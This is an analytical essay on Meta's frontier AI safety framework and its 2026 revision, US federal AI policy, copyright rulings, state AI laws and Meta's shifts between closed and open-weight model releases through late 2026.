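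The framework's most serious weakness, for a company that publishes weights, is that it relies on marginal risk and sets no limit on how far the baseline may rise. Just Security, which defends the method, notes that marginal risk varies by attacker, since a government may have a powerful closed model while a small group relies on open ones. The framework can account for this because its scenarios specify the attacker, but the baseline can still rise.

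The framework might not have covered some of Meta's models at all. Its introduction applies it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary includes only those that "exceed" them. Under the glossary's definition, a Llama model slightly behind the best closed models would not be covered, even though publishing it could give many more people access to dangerous abilities.

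No US law at the time required Meta to follow the framework, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out. The group wanted binding, independent evaluations. Meta's policy could still do some good without them, because it gave employees and critics a public promise to hold the company to, though Meta could rewrite that promise.

### The 2026 replacement

Meta rewrote its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows that the consequence "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and "Release" became "Deploy". Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which also introduced the safety report for its new model Muse Spark.

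That is more true of the tests than of the consequences. A model is now high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be a material factor. This test is easier to meet than "uniquely enable", so more models should count as high-risk. A model is critical if further development alone could contribute substantially to a scenario, or if deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

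The 2026 version changes the policy less than its more permissive-sounding labels suggest. The 2025 version also let Meta reduce a model's risk and then proceed. Meta must still bring the risk down to moderate before deployment and validate the safeguards it relies on. The main loss is clarity, because "Do not release" was a simpler promise for outsiders to check.

Meta also fixed much of the baseline problem. An outcome is now net new if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". In the hypothetical, the rival's release would no longer help to remove the outcome from the list, and Meta's model would still be a material factor for an amateur who used it, so the model would apparently stay high-risk. But under the glossary, the control group in an uplift study still has access to existing AI models, so the study would again find no uplift. The new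 framework does not explain which comparison takes priority.

The definition of a frontier model is also wider, and now includes any model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, or that was trained with at least 10^26 operations. A model also qualifies if it is as advanced as one that Meta has previously found dangerous, so it is no longer exempt just because it is slightly behind a competitor's.

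Meta now sets numerical thresholds for some tests. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it high until it has run harder tests. For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of a minimum standard for safeguards: the model must refuse or answer safely 80% of the time on a set of risky questions, and 40% of the time when testers use common tricks to get around its safeguards. The 40% threshold is low, since a model could give unsafe answers to more than half of the disguised questions and still pass, though Meta says it may raise the standard for more capable models.

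Meta added loss of control to its list of risks. It divides this risk into losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. Meta also listed nuclear and radiological weapons and the control of physical machines as areas for further research.

Meta still decides whether to release a model. The new framework names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people responsible, and it protects employees who report violations. Meta also promises to publish a report explaining its tests and reasoning for each frontier release. Outsiders will have much more to examine than they did in 2025, but they still can't stop a release. The section on benefits is almost unchanged, and the main text still doesn't mention China.

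The largest change for open models comes from how Meta tests safeguards. For a closed model, Meta assumes attackers can only send requests and look for tricks. For an open-weight release, it assumes they can also retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the worst case. Refusals and filters may make a high-risk model acceptable on Meta's own servers, but they would rarely be enough for published weights, because a skilled user can remove them. In practice, the new rules let Meta sell or use a high-risk model without releasing its weights.

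This is in some tension with the March 2025 submission. If a Chinese company published a dangerous model, Meta's own rules could prevent Meta from publishing a competitor, the outcome it had warned the White House about. Mark Zuckerberg had already linked caution about open-sourcing to the risks of superintelligence in July 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. Meta wrote in the 2025 framework that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". It removed that sentence from the 2026 version, which treats open release as one of several kinds of deployment. Meta can still release models openly, and Fortune reports that it returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a series of smaller models trained from Muse Spark.

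## What the government and Meta did afterwards

By December 2026 Meta had most of what it wanted on open models but very little on copyright. The administration had also tried to restrain state AI laws, with little success. Meanwhile, Meta had begun keeping its best models closed.

| What Meta asked for | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions on open models, including export controls | The AI Action Plan encouraged open models, and American companies could still publish weights | Largely granted |
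| Help with exporting open models | The plan proposed exporting American AI to allies, models included | Partly granted |
| Federal agencies using open models | Agencies got approved access to Llama, alongside closed models | Partly granted |
| An executive order declaring that training is fair use | Trump agreed with the idea in a speech, but the plan left it out | Not granted |
| Relief from differing state laws | The administration put pressure on states, and three large ones passed laws anyway | Mostly not granted |

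### Open models in the plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its reasoning in the section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is close to Meta's. The White House wrote that America needed "leading open models founded on American values", and that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to the vendors of closed models. It said that open models "could become global standards" in some areas of business and in academic research, a more cautious claim than Meta's prediction of a single worldwide standard. It also wrote that the decision to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer", which was the point that mattered most to Meta.

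The measures that follow are modest and don't change what a developer may lawfully publish. The government would help start-ups and academics buy computing power without long contracts, give researchers more access to private companies' computers and models, and bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. This modest plan suited Meta well because it had mostly asked the government to leave open models alone.

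The plan was less definite on exports. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models, software and standards for allied countries. That suits a company selling chips or cloud services at least as well as one giving its models away. The plan's specific proposals on export controls cover chips and chipmaking equipment. The White House also called for "strong export controls on sensitive technologies" without naming model weights, and did not promise that weights would stay free of controls.

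In the same document, the White House wrote that powerful models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It assigned testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. CAISI would evaluate frontier systems together with their developers, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

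The White House did not explain what would happen if an American model did badly in these tests, or require developers to wait for the results before publishing weights. The plan therefore contains no rule for a model that is both open, which the government wanted to encourage, and dangerous, which it wanted to detect.

### Federal access to Llama

On 22 September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced an arrangement giving federal agencies access to Llama. Llama was already free to download, so the GSA had no price to negotiate. Instead, it checked that Llama met federal requirements so that each agency wouldn't have to.

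This fell short of the preference for open models that Meta had wanted. The plan had recommended a purchasing system through which any agency could choose among several models and customise them, also with no preference for open ones. Nor was Llama much cheaper, because in August the GSA had made deals for OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude at a nominal $1 per agency, and an agency running its own copy of Llama has to pay for the computers. The announcement gave agencies access to Llama, but it isn't evidence of how many went on to run it.

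### Copyright

The plan does not address fair use, but Trump did in his speech at its launch. He argued that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every book and article a model learned from. He compared training to a person reading and said that China wasn't paying. This was roughly Meta's position, but none of the three executive orders on AI that he signed that day concerned copyright.

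The courts have continued to decide the question case by case. In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had trained Llama on copies of their books from online pirate libraries. Chhabria found that Meta's purpose in using the books was very different from their original purpose, and that the authors had produced no meaningful evidence of harm to their sales.

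Meta's victory was narrow. The ruling applied only to the thirteen authors who sued, and it left open their claim that Meta had unlawfully distributed books while downloading them. Chhabria wrote that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", and that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought authors could do better by showing that a model might flood the market with competing books.

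Two days earlier William Alsup, a judge in the same court, had ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is generally fair use therefore remains open, and Meta still lacks the general declaration it wanted, despite the favourable ruling in its own case.

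### State laws

In the plan, the White House told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws". The funding condition is weaker than preemption, because a state can give up the money and keep its law.

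Three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate rejected a much stronger measure when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump used the limited powers a president has in this area, signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

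States kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

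A developer that has one serious incident may therefore face two different deadlines, the kind of inconsistency Meta had complained about. This seems tolerable, since a company can meet the shorter deadline. Meta also already publishes a safety framework. The audits will probably matter more to Meta, because its framework gives outsiders no right to check its conclusions.

### Whether Meta influenced the plan

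The administration had announced its direction in the January 2025 executive order and the request for comments, before Meta submitted its response. The plan's section on open models came after that response and makes some of the same arguments, but this is not enough to show that Meta's lobbying succeeded.

Government support for open models also predated the Trump administration. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary on the plan, notes that Biden's executive order included little about them beyond proposed tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A later NTIA report, still under Biden, was far more positive, though the agency had less power to set policy. Meta had also sent comments to the NTIA and may have had some influence at that stage, as may the others who commented.

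Other companies also asked the White House in 2025 to support open models and override state laws, so the government would still have received Meta's main arguments several times if Meta had sent nothing. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had also given officials their own reason to want American competitors.

The White House does not seem to have written the section with Meta particularly in mind. It praised open models partly because scientists need access to a model's "weights and training data", but Meta published Llama's weights and not its training data.

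Better evidence of influence would be an official's account of how the section came about, an earlier draft, or an unusual proposal that appeared first in Meta's comments and then in the plan. Meta's most specific request was for the executive order on fair use, which Trump didn't issue with the plan. Meta's support may still have made officials more confident in a policy they already preferred.

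### Muse Spark and the move to closed models

In July 2025, a week after the White House left release decisions to developers, Zuckerberg warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, called for caution about open-sourcing. Meta acted on this warning in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Meta had created to catch up with its competitors. Meta did not publish the model's weights, so people could use it only through Meta.

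Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons but wants to offer good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). Meta can monitor and correct a model on its own servers, which explains the security reason. The performance reason is less clear, since publishing a model's weights does not make it worse. Wang may have meant that the model works best inside Meta's own products.

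Money is another plausible reason, though Wang did not mention it in his statement. Closed models had earned more, and Meta was spending heavily on the new division.

### The government's request to review Meta's models

In June 2026 the New York Times, citing four people familiar with the confidential request, reported that the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review. According to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), Meta was the only major American developer without such an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government to test unreleased models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give it early access to their models.

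Meta told Reuters that it shared the goal of "robust and secure frontier AI", was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". It is unclear whether Meta then signed. Its friendly reply suggests that it did not oppose all government testing. In its 2024 comments, Meta had objected to compulsory benchmarks, but this review was voluntary.

The request was part of a broader change in policy. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The same month the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security. The administration had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in early 2025, but it was now restricting some of the best American models, although these were closed models.

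Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. The White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so Tech Brew's report that the framework leaves out open-weight models is hard to check. If the report is right, the framework exempts the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

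The testers' independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the testing centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House wants American models to beat Chinese ones, so it has a reason to prefer reassuring results.

### The return to open weights

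In the summer of 2026 Meta again supported open models, signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also signed it, but Anthropic did not. The Harvard study had listed Amazon as an opponent of open models on little evidence.

The signatories were more candid about the dangers of open models than Meta had been in the quoted parts of its submission. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

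On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports his argument that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models are needed to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Meta's 2025 submission had warned against restricting American open models. In the essay, Zuckerberg opposed a different policy, "restricting access to foreign open source models", and asked the government to remove the obstacles that American developers face. Nolan suggests that Meta also hoped to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

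Meta promised that day to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It did so on 15 October, but by then it had better models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish that model's weights. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models yet, which developers can use only through Meta's own services.

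The open version has 816 billion parameters, or weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because people would use it without the filters on Meta's servers. The company said the model met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that a full evaluation report would follow. Meta should have published the report before the weights, because it could no longer withdraw the model if outside experts found a serious problem in the report.

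The licence is stricter than Glimmer's standard open source licence. Companies above a certain revenue need a separate agreement with Meta, but accounts of the limit differ. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) puts it at $20 million over twelve months for companies that sell the model as a hosted service. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) puts it at $20 million a month across a company's whole business.

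Riley also reports that the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. This is somewhat inconsistent with Meta's advice to use open models for national security work, though Meta could make an exception for American agencies, as it did with Llama.

### What Meta's choices imply for its argument

Meta told the White House that open source AI was "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership". Thirteen months later it kept Muse Spark closed, and it did not publish a version of the full model for another six months. No law required Meta to withhold the model. If withholding an American model helps Chinese developers set the standard, Meta's decision had the same effect as a government order covering that model would have had.

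The Chinese lead during those months was large. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimates that the two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Muse Spark Open still trails the best Chinese models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4 against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, though in Meta's own comparison it beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools. Meta therefore held back something useful for half a year.

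Wang's position is that Meta should keep its best model closed and also offer a good open one. This is more modest than the claim in the submission and easier to defend. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after launching the model. That delay gives a company time for safety training and may reduce adoption only slightly. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first, which suggests that an American model does not have to be first or the best to become popular.

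Meta could fairly answer that its own delay differs from a legal restriction. A company can change its mind in a few months, as Meta did, and its decision does not stop anyone else from publishing. An export control would bind every American developer and could outlast the danger that justified it. This is a good argument for leaving the choice to companies when the danger is moderate. But it does not support the claim that restricting open models only weakens the United States, because Meta gave security as a reason for holding back its best work.

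Zuckerberg has been less cautious than Wang about other companies' models. According to Kitson, Zuckerberg suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder, so it isn't secret, but they cannot inspect its weights or run it on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models on similar terms.
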